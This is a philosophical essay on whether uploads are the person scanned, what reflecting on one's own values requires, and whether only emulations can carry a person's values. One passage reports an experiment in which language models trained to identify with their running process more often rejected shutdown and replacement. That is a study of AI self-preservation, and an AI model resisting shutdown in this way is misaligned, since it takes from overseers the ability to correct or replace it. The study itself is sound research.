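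Suppose that Mira's scan was destructive too. The machine did exactly the same thing to her and Tomas, so either both survived or both died. One of the two uploads is therefore wrong, and we can't tell which from what they say. Neither premise in the argument about Mira depends on whether she survives, and a faithful upload of her is equally likely to say "I survived" whether she did or not. Its saying so is therefore not evidence either way.

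This holds only once we know that the copy is faithful. Before that, what the upload says can help show whether the copying worked. If Mira's upload announced that Mira was dead, the engineers might reasonably suspect that the copying had lost something. On a psychological theory of identity, evidence that the copy is good is indirectly evidence that Mira survived. But Tomas's upload would provide the same kind of evidence by insisting that Tomas had not survived.

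Chalmers predicts that if gradual uploading ever happens, most people will become convinced that it is a form of survival, because those who go through it will say that everything seems the same and that they are still present. This forecast is very plausible. But the uploads would say the same even if the procedure had killed the original people, provided that the replacement parts worked properly. To decide whether to believe them, we have to return to the arguments about overlapping parts and continuous consciousness.

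The respondent's argument predicts an upload's first reaction better than its settled opinion. A faithful copy of Tomas can change its mind as he could, and it may have new evidence to consider. Suppose he expected to die mainly because he doubted that a computer could be conscious. If his upload is conscious, it has the best possible evidence that this doubt was mistaken. The staff can't share that evidence, since an unconscious copy that behaved the same way would also say it was conscious. The discovery proves only that the upload is someone, not that it is Tomas, but it removes one of his reasons for saying "death", and a reasonable man might end up agreeing with Mira.

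People may also be poor judges of what they believe. A philosophy student might argue for years that copies are other people, yet her upload could wake, remember her mother's face, and find that it can't take those arguments seriously. The upload would still be a faithful copy if the student would have reacted the same way in its position. So the company might not learn much about how uploads will react by giving customers a questionnaire about teletransporters before the scan.

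### Learning that it is the copy

In the harmless version of the story, an engineer eventually tells the upload that it is the upload and that Mira went home at noon. The upload might already have known every fact about the day that a newspaper could print, including that a woman named Mira had a scan and that at seven she was making supper when a computer in the basement started running her upload. But it didn't know which of the two it was. Now it learns where it is, what it is running on and how its memories reached it.

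When the upload learns that it is an upload, it has not yet learned that it isn't Mira. If a person can survive as an upload, "I am the upload" and "I am Mira" may both be true, just as "I am in the basement" and "I am Mira" may be. But the upload now has evidence of branching, so it can no longer rely on Shoemaker's presumption. It needs a reason to call itself Mira, and the reasons available depend partly on whether the person who was scanned is still alive.

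The case for keeping the belief is strongest after a destructive scan. Parfit suggests that an earlier person and a later person are the same if they are psychologically continuous and neither is continuous with anyone else living at the other's time. A destructive scan that produces only one upload meets this condition. Mira's upload could accept everything the engineer says about the scanner and still reply that she has survived an unusual operation. Even Tomas's upload would have to find something wrong with the condition before it could object. In the harmless version, the upload can't use this argument because the woman at home is also continuous with the person scanned.

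If the company runs two equal uploads after a destructive scan, each can make the more cautious claim that it is Mira if anyone now alive is. Shoemaker reaches the same kind of conclusion by imagining that he is one of two people produced when a man named Jones splits like an amoeba. Any objection to calling him Jones applies equally to the other person, so he concludes that he is Jones if anyone now alive is. In the harmless version, Mira's upload would need a further argument to make this claim, because the woman at home also has Mira's body.

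The upload might weaken its belief that it is Mira in either of two ways. It might become less sure, since it has inherited no proof of any theory of identity, and being an upload doesn't make it easier to settle the arguments that left Chalmers undecided about destructive uploading. Or it might stop claiming to be Mira and claim only to descend from her. Parfit calls the earlier person an "ancestral self" and a later one a "descendant self". The upload could then say that Mira is its ancestral self, which is true whether or not the woman at home is still alive, and whatever she thinks about it.

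An upload can also have good, harmless reasons to abandon the belief that it is the person scanned. If it has inherited a biological or closest-continuer theory of personal identity, it will conclude that it is somebody else. An upload with no theory at all might want a new name simply because two people now answer to the old one.

Dropping the belief is hard in practice because the upload will still remember things in the first person. Parfit imagines asking someone in this position whether he has heard a piece of music before. He might have to answer that he is sure he quasi-remembers hearing it, but not sure that he was the one who heard it. Few people could talk this way for a whole day. An upload that has decided it isn't Mira will probably still say "I loved that café" and correct itself only when the difference matters, such as when someone asks it to repay Mira's debt.

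The upload's unfinished intentions also need sorting out. The upload and the woman at home both intend to write to the bank, but only one letter is needed. Parfit introduces quasi-intentions to describe how a person can settle this in advance. Normally I can intend only my own actions, and if I want someone else to act I have to ask him. But someone who is about to divide can form an intention that one of the resulting people will wake up with. Before the scan, Mira could decide that as the woman at home she will write the letter, and that as the upload she will learn Portuguese. This works only because she can tell the two apart beforehand, and only if neither of them changes her mind.

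Parfit notes a limit to such planning. Someone torn between duty and desire can't escape the conflict by assigning his duty to one successor and his desire to the other. If Mira leaves her tax return to the upload, the upload wakes up with her dislike of tax returns and the same choice to make, and may well think of leaving the return to Mira.

### Whether taking oneself to be Mira can help make it true

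Some philosophers think that the facts about an upload's identity are not so separate from the upload's opinion of them. In *Surviving Death* (2010), Mark Johnston argues that there is no persisting self, so the presence or absence of one in the upload can't settle whether it is the person scanned. He thinks that what a person can survive depends on her dispositions to identify with future people, which roughly means caring about what will happen to them as she cares about her own future. He calls our identities "Protean", and concludes that good people survive death in "the onward rush of humankind", because they care about everyone who comes after them in the way that others care only about themselves.

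If Johnston is right, Mira could survive the same scanning process that kills Tomas, because she was disposed to identify with her upload and he wasn't. Both uploads would then be telling the truth. Their reports would also be evidence about identity, because a faithful copy's attitudes are a good guide to the original's, and the original's attitudes would partly determine whether the person survived. So the claim that the reports carry no evidence about identity relies on the assumption that a person's survival doesn't depend on what she thinks about it.

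Conventionalists reject the same assumption. David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller, in *How to Be a Conventional Person* (2004), argue that a person is a conscious being together with a set of conventions about what such beings survive, some of which are built into how that being thinks. We don't notice the conventions when everyone agrees, as they do about surviving a night's sleep. The puzzle cases are hard because the conventions for them haven't been settled. On this view, members of a community that treated uploading as survival, and planned their lives accordingly, could be right that they would survive it, even if neighbours with different conventions would not.

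David Mark Kovacs reaches a related view by considering what "I" refers to. In *Self-Made People* (2016), he starts from the fact that many overlapping things are candidates for being me, such as my whole body and my body without one fingertip. He argues that our beliefs about ourselves help determine which of them "I" refers to. *Diachronic Self-Making* (2020) extends this to candidates that last for different lengths of time. One candidate for being Mira ends at the destructive scan, and another continues through the upload's life. If Mira firmly believes that she will wake up as an upload, her "I" refers to the longer-lived candidate, and her belief is true.

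The obvious objection to conventionalism is that people can be wrong about what they will survive. Mira might come to believe that she will live on as the chatbot trained on her emails, and care about its future as she now cares about her own, but she still wouldn't survive as the chatbot. Conventionalists can fairly reply that attitudes only decide between candidates that are already good enough, and that a chatbot isn't one. But if an upload is good enough, conventionalism implies that Tomas can save his life on the morning of the scan by taking a pill that makes him identify with it, and that the company's advertisements have saved many people in the same way. When Tomas lies awake the night before and wonders whether he will die, he seems to be asking about something that a pill couldn't change.

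Kovacs also has to account for people who change their minds about whether a copy would be them. At 30 Mira thought that copies were other people, and at 50 she thinks that her upload will be her. If her beliefs fix what "I" refers to, her "I" seems to refer to one thing at 30 and another at 50, although she would say that one person had changed her opinion. Kovacs avoids the contradiction by accepting that people can overlap, sharing some stages of life. That is a lot to accept, and anyone who finds it easier to believe that one woman changed her mind will want a different theory.

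Two claimants can also be equally sincere. In the harmless version, the woman at home and the upload may each say "I am Mira" and deny that the other is. If sincerely identifying as Mira were enough to be Mira, they would both be her, which leads to the same contradiction as with uploads A and B. Johnston can answer that only Mira's dispositions before the scan count. But Mira may have been disposed to care about both of them in the special way, and then the contradiction returns. Allowing for overlapping people would help here too, but it would mean that two women had shared Mira's body since birth and that nobody could have counted them until the company decided to switch on its machine.

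These problems come from the claim that attitudes determine numerical identity. If attitudes instead help determine something looser, such as which future people it makes sense for Mira to care about as she cares about herself, then she can have two such people and Tomas can have none without contradiction. This makes a weaker version of Johnston's view quite attractive, on which Mira's attitudes may affect whether uploading gives her what she wants from survival, even if they can't affect whether the upload is her. She and Tomas would then differ more in what they had to lose than in whether they survived.

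### An experiment on systems that can already be copied

Nobody can interview an upload yet, but language models can already run in many copies, and experimenters can change what a model says about itself. For *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (October 2026), Hao and Ho trained five publicly available models on short question-and-answer dialogues that defined "I" as the model's file of learned parameters, the process now running, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues stated when that thing would persist or end, but contained no wishes or plans. Before training, fewer than 1 percent of answers accepted that an identical copy was "me". After training, 70 percent did for models trained to identify with their parameters, 80 percent for goals and 83 percent for preferences, but none did for models trained to identify with the running process. The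 training had practically taught these answers, since it defined what counted as the same self. It also affected the models' choices. Untrained models approved being shut down and replaced by an identical copy 47 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for models that identified with their parameters and 11 percent for those that identified with the running process. Models that identified with something copyable were also more willing to have themselves copied when there was no practical benefit, although this was partly because they were more willing to approve copying in general. The models chose between labelled options in imaginary situations, another model scored the choices, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. They don't claim that the models are conscious. The models also have no remembered human life to explain, so the experiment can't tell us which self-conception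 an upload would adopt. It does give some reason to expect that an upload which thinks "I am this running process" would object to a shutdown that an upload which thinks "I am Mira, wherever she is running" would accept.

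## What it takes to reflect on one's own values

A person can reflect on her values whatever she thinks about copies and survival. Reflecting on them means asking whether to keep, revise or drop them, and being moved by the answer. Suppose Ruth, a surgeon, notices that she takes on difficult operations partly because her colleagues admire her for them. She dislikes this about herself and decides to change. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, and especially about how much Ruth must share with her past and future selves.

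### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the least demanding account. It distinguishes first-order desires, such as Ruth's desire for admiration, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have some other desire. An actor who wants to feel envy so that he can play Iago has a second-order desire, even if he hopes that envy never affects what he does offstage. Ruth goes further because she wants her patients' needs, not her love of admiration, to move her when she chooses her cases. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He calls a creature without such volitions a wanton, because it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

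Two addicts can therefore have the same craving, but one hates it and takes the drug against his will, while the other is glad to have it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that Frankfurt holds the second, willing addict morally responsible because he acts freely, even though the desire he acts on only happens to be one he wants to act on.

Frankfurt says a person "identifies" with a desire when she stands behind it in this way. "Endorses" is a clearer word, because Ruth can stand behind a desire without an opinion about which person she is.

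Frankfurt (2005) later described reflection as a division of consciousness. We take part in what goes on in our minds while also observing it from a distance, and we can approve or disapprove of what we find. Ruth could do all of this in an afternoon. She has to remember the question long enough to answer it, but Frankfurt's account doesn't require her to have wanted admiration last year, or to keep disapproving of that desire next year.

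### When the questions can stop

Ruth's wish to care less about admiration is also a desire, and she may have it only because her colleagues admire modesty. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asked what gives a second-order volition any special relation to oneself. If Ruth needs a third-order desire to endorse her wish, she will need a fourth-order desire to endorse the third, and so on without end. Frankfurt had written that a person can end the series with a decisive commitment, but Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there.

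*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) follows Frankfurt's attempts to answer. In one, he compares questioning one's desires to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could always check the total again, but she isn't being arbitrary if she stops once her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Likewise, Ruth can stop questioning her desires once she finds no conflict among her answers and expects none. In 1992 Frankfurt added that she need only be satisfied, meaning that her mind as a whole has no tendency to change its condition. Satisfaction isn't another desire, so it needs no further endorsement.

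This stops the regress, but a lack of doubts doesn't give a desire much authority. Ruth might be satisfied because she is too tired to think of anything better. Another objection, from the philosopher Christopher Evan Franklin, is that people can act in a self-determined way without being satisfied. That seems right, because if Ruth turns down a glamorous operation while half wanting it, the refusal is still her own.

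A person who endorses one desire may also be tempted to pretend that a rival desire isn't hers. Peeters recounts David Velleman's discussion of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks he became ill from trying to disown the hatred, not from having mixed feelings. Ruth would probably do better to admit that she loves admiration and then decide how much weight to give that desire.

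### Policies that tie a life together

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Michael Bratman (2000) argues that adult humans reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as agents who persist through long projects. He uses the last two features to explain why some of the attitudes we reach by reflection represent where we stand.

Suppose that in January Ruth adopts a policy of giving no weight to admiration when she chooses her cases. Unlike a wish, a policy settles a question, so she needn't reopen it every week. It also connects different times in her life. The January policy is about later choices, including those she will make in June, and when she refuses a showy operation in June she understands herself to be carrying out what she decided in January. Bratman's argument runs roughly as follows:

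1. As the psychological view of personal identity holds, a person lasts because psychological links connect the parts of her life.
2. Part of the function of a policy about what to count as a reason is to create and support such links.
3. So a policy of this kind can speak for the person in a way that a passing desire can't.

Bratman calls these self-governing policies. On his account, as Franklin summarises it, a decision is self-determined when a desire causes it, the agent has a self-governing policy of treating that desire as a reason, and she is satisfied with that policy. An ideal, such as an ideal of citizenship, can serve in place of a policy. The policy's authority comes from its role in her life, so she avoids the regress because she doesn't need a higher desire to endorse the policy.

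Franklin points out that the account depends on a psychological-continuity theory of personal identity. If the biological view is right, Ruth's policies do nothing to make her the same person over time. This is a serious weakness, because the dispute about identity is so unsettled. Bratman's defenders could give up the claim about identity and say that a policy represents Ruth's own standpoint because it organises what she does over the years, whatever makes her one person. This explanation is less ambitious, but it would still work if the biological view turned out to be right.

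It wouldn't answer Franklin's other objections. An unwilling addict's craving also connects the parts of his life, yet he feels alienated from it, so those connections aren't enough to make the craving his own. Franklin also imagines Kevin, who is torn over whether to spend the summer on philosophy or with his family. In a moment of awakening, Kevin judges that he should spend it with his family, and decides to do so. The decision seems to be his own, although he had no prior policy in its favour that he was satisfied with. Bratman can say that the addict's craving pushes him without settling where he stands. Kevin's case is harder for Bratman to explain, because people sometimes discover where they stand by deciding.

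A further question is how firmly Ruth should keep to her policies. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) says that governing oneself over time takes both good choices at each time and planned connections between them. He discusses Sartre's young man, who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French, and who can't rank the two. The young man decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each decision rests on something he values, but Bratman thinks that by switching he governs himself less fully over time. Changing plans because of new information is different, as when a law student learns that she has conclusive reason to move from criminal law to tort law. She would be stubborn to refuse, and her larger plan to earn a law degree continues.

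Bratman admits that someone could deny that plans should hold when the reasons are evenly matched, so he compares one person at different times with several people acting together. When two friends paint a house, each intends that they paint it partly through the other's intentions, and they fit their detailed plans together. Someone who decides in the morning how to answer questions at an evening interview, and then answers that way, does something similar, although her evening self can't influence her morning self. The comparison helps explain why constancy is worth having, but it doesn't show that reflection requires constancy, since Sartre's young man seems to be reflecting on both occasions.

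### One life to lead

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard argues that an agent lasts over time, without relying on any theory of what a person is. She supposes for the sake of argument that Parfit is right, and that no deep fact makes a woman named Ruth identical to the woman who will have her body next year. She argues that Ruth still has practical reasons to regard the two as one agent.

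The argument begins with a single moment, in which Ruth wants many things but has only one body to act with. After surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of his brain, one man tried to hug his wife with one arm and push her away with the other. People have to settle such conflicts to get anything done, and when they deliberate, they can't just wait to see which desire wins. Ruth has to choose for a reason, and in doing so she treats some principle as expressing what she herself wants.

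Most of what people choose also takes time. Nobody can have a career or a friendship for only a minute, and to reform how she chooses operations, Ruth has to rely on someone to choose differently next month. Korsgaard argues that anyone who takes up such a project already regards herself as the person who will carry it on. "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," she writes, reversing the usual view that we lead one life because we are one person.

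Parfit compared a person to a nation, which is nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways. Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state, which citizens form by adopting a way of resolving conflicts and making decisions, without any extra entity. She thinks the human body is the basic unit of action only because of the technology we have. Thomas Nagel imagined people whom a machine replicates in new matter every year. Korsgaard would count a series of these replicas as one person, because it could carry out plans and keep up relationships. She wouldn't count several copies existing at once as one person, since they wouldn't necessarily share a life.

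Korsgaard's account allows people to change a great deal. If Ruth wanted to be braver and took a drug that made her so, she could remain the same agent, because she started the change herself. If somebody drugged her without her knowledge, the continuity that matters to Korsgaard would be missing, even if Ruth ended up equally brave. Korsgaard leaves open what to say about people transformed by a tragedy, and many real changes of values resemble theirs.

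The argument shows convincingly that long projects need someone to continue them, but it is less clear that this must be the person who started them. A dying historian can plan a book that a colleague will finish, and she can care very much how it turns out. Korsgaard allows that a group of people can make itself into an agent. If so, the need to carry out a project explains why there must be one agent, but not why that agent must be one human being.

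### Taking up one's own past

Suppose by March Ruth has lost her enthusiasm for the January policy. A friend tells her she should keep to it because she is the person who adopted it. Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, explains why that reason is not enough. People can make up their minds and act only in the present. In January, Ruth could predict or try to influence what she would think in March, but she couldn't do that thinking in advance. Ferrero uses the term "temporal self" for the person as she is at a given time, with direct control only over what she thinks and does then. Each temporal self has to accept or reject the practical standpoint it inherits, meaning the commitments that determine where the person stands.

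The friend's remark could mean that Ruth is continuous with the woman who adopted the policy. She is, but people can remain continuous while their values change completely, so this gives her no strong reason to agree with her earlier self. The friend could instead mean that Ruth is an integrated agent, committed to holding the parts of her life together. But whether she is still integrated with her January self depends partly on whether she now accepts the standpoint she had then, so the friend would be assuming what Ruth is trying to decide. Her past agreement may count in favour of the policy, but it can't settle the matter.

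A person's temporal selves, meaning the person at different times, could cooperate for different reasons, like neighbours who want the same fence. Ferrero thinks the temporal selves of a fully integrated agent must also share a single standpoint, and he calls this sharing temporal identification. It usually happens without thought, which is why people mistake it for something they simply have.

Parfit's Russian nobleman is a socialist as a young man and expects to abandon his ideals when he is old. The young man and the old man are continuous, and the law could hold the old man to the young man's debts, but neither shares the other's standpoint. Ferrero adds a version in which the change is gradual. In middle age the nobleman still accepts some of his youthful politics and already holds some of the views he will have in old age. He is partly integrated with both the young man and the old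 man, who are not integrated with each other at all.

Ferrero's argument is about what it takes to pursue long projects as a single agent. He doesn't claim that everyone has to live as an integrated agent, and he imagines people in a stable environment whose projects never last longer than a day and who don't need to share a standpoint with themselves next month. The old nobleman can reflect on his conservatism as carefully as anyone, even if he shares little with the young socialist.

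### Planning for a self one rejects

Hinchman (2016), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, goes further and doubts that there is any "metaphysical imperative" to maintain one's identity through time. The phrase comes from Watson's reading of Bratman. Bratman accepted the reading and explained that he was making a claim about what agency is, not recommending integrity as an ideal. Hinchman objects that an agent who forms an intention has to claim a settled identity but doesn't need to have one.

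Bratman begins with a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's. A billionaire will give you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two. You don't have to drink it, because by noon the money will already be yours. It seems impossible to form the intention, and Bratman's explanation is that you expect to regret carrying it out. On his account, a person can intend to do something later only if she expects not to regret following through.

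Hinchman replies with another case. You are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents, and you plan to spend a week with them first to show that you love them. You expect that after joining you will regret that week for the rest of your life, but you can still plan it. Hinchman concludes that the regret that counts is the regret you would have in a future you project when you make the plan, in which you look back fairly on having trusted your earlier decision. That future needn't be the one you expect.

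Hinchman uses the example of an addict to argue that someone can plan without having a settled identity. The addict has resolved to give up drugs, but he plans a purchase anyway and goes to his dealer's house, where fear tempts him to run away. Hinchman accepts for the sake of argument that the addict is too divided for the purchase to be fully attributable to him. Even so, the addict claims the plan as his own, and running away would be irrational from the standpoint of that plan.

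Hinchman's argument is about intentions, but it matters for values too. If Ruth knew that an illness would soon change her character, she could still ask what she ought to care about now and act on her answer. The cult case shows that she doesn't need a future self who will agree with her. She may still need some kind of past, since Hinchman thinks that people learn to hold themselves accountable by actually feeling regret. She also couldn't reform her working habits if she expected to lose her values every night. So Hinchman gives good reason to relax the demand for unity over time, but not to drop it.

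### Capacity, ownership and mandate

Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate three questions: whether someone can reflect on values, whether those values are their own, and whether they have the authority to reach a conclusion on someone else's behalf.

To reflect on one's own values, being able to remember and act on new decisions matters more than remembering one's past. Suppose an accident destroys Ruth's memories of her life but leaves her intelligence and her ability to form new memories. In hospital she notices how much she enjoys the nurses' praise, finds this a little ridiculous, and resolves to stop fishing for it. The next day she remembers her resolution and keeps it. She can reflect on her values even though she can't remember her life before the accident. If she forgot every resolution within a minute, she might still disapprove of a desire, but she could hardly revise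 a value.

A person can understand and assess a value without owning it. A man who undergoes a religious conversion at 40 may read his old diaries, fully understand his former ambition, weigh it up and explain why it once attracted him, but it is no longer his. For Korsgaard, it also matters how he acquired his new values. Values he argued himself into are his own work, while values a cult imposed on him began as someone else's, though he could make them more his own by later endorsing them on reflection. Ownership may even outlast the capacity to reflect. Franklin notes that Agnieszka Jaworska grounds ownership in what people care about, partly so that it can include small children and people with Alzheimer's disease who can no longer form attitudes about their own desires.

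Shared values and good reasoning don't give one person a mandate to decide for another. Suppose two sisters grew up in the same church with the same beliefs, and one of them thinks it over for a year and leaves. Her reasoning may be excellent, and her sister might have reached the same conclusion, but she can't resign her sister's membership. But a son with power of attorney can make decisions for his mother even if he has never shared her values. His mandate comes from consent, law or a recognised role. We rarely notice this within a single life, because we normally let a convert leave his old clubs without asking how much he still has in common with the person he was when he joined.

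If Mira's upload decided that Mira had cared too much about her career, and gave up that ambition, it would have shown that it could reflect. But it might be unclear whether the ambition was the upload's own, and Mira herself would continue her career as before.

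## Whether reflection depends on identifying with the person scanned

Someone might object that the upload in this example couldn't have been reflecting on its own values unless it took itself to be Mira. The ambition came from Mira's life. Unless the upload regards that life as its own, it is only examining another woman's ambition, as a biographer might. In steps, the argument runs:

1. To reflect on one's own values is to ask whether to go on endorsing values one already has.
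2. A newly started upload has only the values that the original's life formed.
3. To treat those values as one's own, one must treat that life as one's own.
4. So an upload can reflect on its own values only if it identifies with the original.

An upload identifies with the original if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is the person scanned. Tomas's upload insists that Tomas is dead and that it is somebody else. It has a full set of convictions and can debate them, but if the argument is sound, none of them are its own to revise. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to look for a fault in the premises.

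### Testing the premises

The definition of reflection seems too narrow, because people also ask whether to adopt values they don't have. Mira might wonder whether to start caring about how farm animals live. But she would answer by drawing on a value she already has, such as her dislike of cruelty, so the objection barely weakens the argument.

The words "go on" matter more. If the upload is a new person, it had never endorsed anything before this evening, so it can begin to endorse Mira's ambition but can't go on endorsing it. It still faces the same question, with most of the same considerations on each side. A sixteen-year-old girl who asks for the first time whether she believes what her parents taught her may never have endorsed it in Frankfurt's sense either, but she is clearly reflecting on her own beliefs.

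The claim that the upload has only Mira's values is roughly true when a faithful copy first wakes, but it soon stops being true. Within days the upload may strongly object to being paused overnight, which Mira never had to think about. A less accurate copy might also have traits that came from copying errors rather than from anyone's life. If the tracing software missed some connections and the upload no longer cares for music, believing it is Mira won't make this indifference its own, and will probably make it look like damage.

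The remaining premise, about treating Mira's life as one's own, can mean two things. It might mean accepting her life as the history that formed one. Tomas's upload can do this for Tomas's life while denying that it is Tomas, so on this reading the conclusion doesn't follow. Or it might mean believing that one is the person who lived that life. Then the conclusion follows, but the premise looks false, since people own many values that other people's lives formed, such as a sense of fairness learned from a grandmother.

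A defender can fairly say that the granddaughter made fairness her own by living with it. She tried it out in the playground, got into trouble for it and kept it anyway, whereas the upload has done nothing yet. But in that case the upload lacks practice, which it could get in a few weeks without changing its mind about who it is. Believing that it is Mira would not be a substitute. Identifying with a life also doesn't guarantee ownership of its values. Parfit's old nobleman rejects the politics he held as a young socialist, though he never doubts that he was that young man.

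Some values do depend on identifying with the person scanned. Suppose Mira keeps the family house because she promised her dying father she would. An upload that denies being Mira can think that the house ought to stay in the family, or that somebody should honour Mira's word, but not that it must keep its own promise. Likewise, if Mira regrets missing the funeral, the upload can wish she had gone, but it can't coherently blame itself. Both values rest on something Mira did, whereas her love of well-made buildings and her dislike of cruelty don't depend on who first felt them.

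Bratman and Korsgaard support the argument less than they might seem to. Both tie reflection to a self that lasts, but for a new upload the ties they need are mostly to its future self. The upload has to expect that it will be the one to carry out next month what it decides today, and it can expect this whatever it thinks about the woman who was scanned.

### Four systems from one scan

Mira is an architect who works sixty hours a week, and before the harmless scan she had begun to wonder whether she should. The company starts four systems from her scan and asks each whether to keep giving most of one's life to work.

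An upload of Mira that identifies as her can clearly reflect on its values. It remembers the birthdays Mira missed, weighs them against the buildings she worked on, and works less if it decides to. The values are also its own, since it holds them, acts on them and can drop them. But identifying as Mira contributes very little to this and might even hinder it, because an upload that believes it missed those birthdays itself has a motive to conclude that the work justified missing them.

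The name also doesn't give the upload the right to decide for the woman at home. If it concludes that Mira should leave her practice, she can listen to its reasons and still choose to stay. After a destructive scan, if the psychological view is true, the upload would be Mira and would be deciding for nobody else. It would have that right because it was Mira, whether or not it believed so. Tomas's upload would have the same right to decide for Tomas, even while denying that it was him.

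Another upload calls herself Nell and says she is a new person with Mira's values. She treats her memories of missing the birthdays as quasi-memories, without claiming that she was the one who missed them. She has the same evidence as the upload calling itself Mira and can reflect just as well, and the values are hers as soon as she endorses them. But she lacks some of Mira's reasons. Mira promised a client that she would finish a library, and Nell didn't, so Nell might apply the same standards and settle on shorter hours. An upload can therefore reach an answer whether or not it identifies with the original, but the answer may differ. Nell has a mandate over her own working hours and doesn't claim one over Mira's.

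The copying that produced Ada lost Mira's memories of her life but kept her temperament, skills and tastes. Like Ruth after her accident, Ada can notice that she starts work at six every morning, decide that this is silly, and stop. She is the clearest counterexample to the premise about treating a life as one's own, because she is revising values that came from a life she doesn't know about. The values she keeps and the decision about her mornings are her own, but she has no authority over Mira's values or decisions.

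Ada's reflection is poorer than Nell's, though. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a woman, Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. Perhaps Mira works so hard because her father used to call her lazy. Nell can remember this and discount the drive accordingly, but Ada has the drive without the memory. If someone told her the story, she could use it as an adopted patient uses a newly found family history of heart disease, without having lived through it. She needs the information, and she can have it without believing that she is Mira.

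The last system is a forecasting program that the company built from the scan and Mira's records to predict her answers. It predicts that after a month's thought she would cut her hours by a third, and its predictions are usually right. But it has no wish to work less or more, and the answer won't change how it runs. It doesn't hold Mira's values or reflect on any of its own. Still, it may be the easiest of the four to give a mandate to. Mira could sign a document that lets it turn down commissions for her. If she wants a delegate that will decide as she would have, the program may suit her better than Nell, who thinks for herself.

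Such a program might not be possible. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses programs that learn to imitate a person by predicting her actions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared such a program to an alien actress, who has to be cleverer than the person she plays because predicting what somebody will do is harder than doing it. Each run of a simulated Mira gives only one answer, so to find out how likely each possible answer is, the program would have to run her many times and count, or find a cleverer method. Wyeth accepts the argument but points out that it doesn't apply to a perfectly deterministic person, since a single run gives the only possible answer.

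A perfect forecaster might then be a program that runs Mira inside itself. If so, someone inside the program does have her standpoint, and the company has unintentionally made another upload. A program that is right only most of the time could probably rely on cruder patterns, such as Mira's habit of agreeing to cut her hours and then not doing it.

### Values that refer to whoever holds them

Wyeth asks how to make a powerful AI system act on a person's values, and suspects that only an emulation can do this exactly. The weak version of his claim is that it is very difficult in practice to build a smarter agent that shares a typical person's aims unless the builders base it, explicitly or implicitly, on an emulation of her. The strong version is that it is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation. Wyeth admits that the strong version is extreme, but thinks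 there is a decent chance that it is true of nearly everyone.

One argument for it, which Wyeth says draws heavily on the thinking of Abram Demski, concerns how limited minds reason:

1. A limited mind can't represent the whole world, so it has to correct itself by considering hypotheses such as "I am wrong in this specific way".
2. These hypotheses are about the mind that considers them, so its picture of the world refers to itself.
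3. Its values rest on that picture, or are at least entangled with it.
4. So its values will naturally tend to refer to itself as well.

Wyeth gives himself as an example. He wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and it isn't enough for him that someone else solves them.

The last step is the weakest. A judge who wants a fair trial has to keep asking whether she is biased, but she needn't care whether she is the one who conducts it. So a mind can constantly think about itself without having aims that refer to itself. Wyeth partly grants this, writing that values are reflective but not necessarily indexical. He counts a truly selfless altruist as a possible exception, because an emulation of a different altruist might serve the first one's aims just as well. Still, the conclusion is believable as a generalisation about people. Most parents want to bring up their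 children themselves, and would not be satisfied with somebody else doing it equally well.

Wyeth also argues from complexity. A person's values may be about as complicated as her mind, in which case the only way to find out exactly what they imply is to run the mind. A list of Mira's values, however long, would leave out what she would say about some case nobody had thought of. Wyeth therefore expects that a machine that succeeded in learning what she wanted by watching her would end up containing a full emulation of her, though he allows that it might not need details such as how she bends her wrist when she flosses.

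This is plausible if a successor has to get Mira's wishes exactly right, but she may not need that. She might be content with one that got them right in all but a few strange cases, as people are content with a good executor. Only the weak claim is relevant to whether she could have such a successor, and it implies that building one would be hard.

Suppose Wyeth is right even about the strong claim. Mira's values need a working copy of her mind to carry them, and Nell has one. She says she is somebody else, but the emulation is equally detailed and still has Mira's character. So the claim requires a successor to work in a certain way, but doesn't require it to think it is Mira. Self-referential values need a self to refer to, but Nell can supply that. If she inherits Mira's wish to design a concert hall, she can understand it as a wish that she, Nell, should design one. Wyeth calls this "re-centring"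 a value on the emulation, and warns that it can fail when a value is highly indexical.

Wyeth also notices a tension in his own position. If each person is the only source of her own values, it isn't clear that even an emulation is good enough. He suspects it is for some people but not others.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who has written a good deal on metaethics (the theory of what claims about value are about), replied to Wyeth's post that the case for emulation depends on a disputed assumption. People mostly have emotions, drives, vague intuitions, and sometimes circular preferences, rather than tidy ones. Dai asks how such a mixture could become a definite set of aims, and sets out two possibilities.

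On one view, no facts determine what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn a particular person's mixture into preferences. On the other, there are no facts of either kind, so a person can only think about which preferences she wants to have until she makes up her mind, in a way that depends on her psychology.

If there is no right answer beyond what Mira would decide, someone has to run her upload to find out what she would settle on, and Wyeth has a good case. But if there is a right way to do the conversion, another thinker could in principle apply it to an accurate description of Mira, and Mira's upload might get it wrong. Dai suggests that an ordinary person's emulation might be unable to make the necessary philosophical progress, or might not be inclined to try. For people like that, the perfect successor could not be an emulation, which is the reverse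 of Wyeth's strong claim.

Wyeth answered that he thought there were basically no such facts. Dai asked whether anyone should base a plan on a metaethical assumption when philosophers disagree so widely and are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Wyeth replied that his plan didn't need the assumption, because if only some uploads worked out what they should value, those uploads could prosper, and the others would have plenty of time once the immediate danger from AI had passed. This is a reasonable defence of the plan, but the strong claim still needs the assumption.

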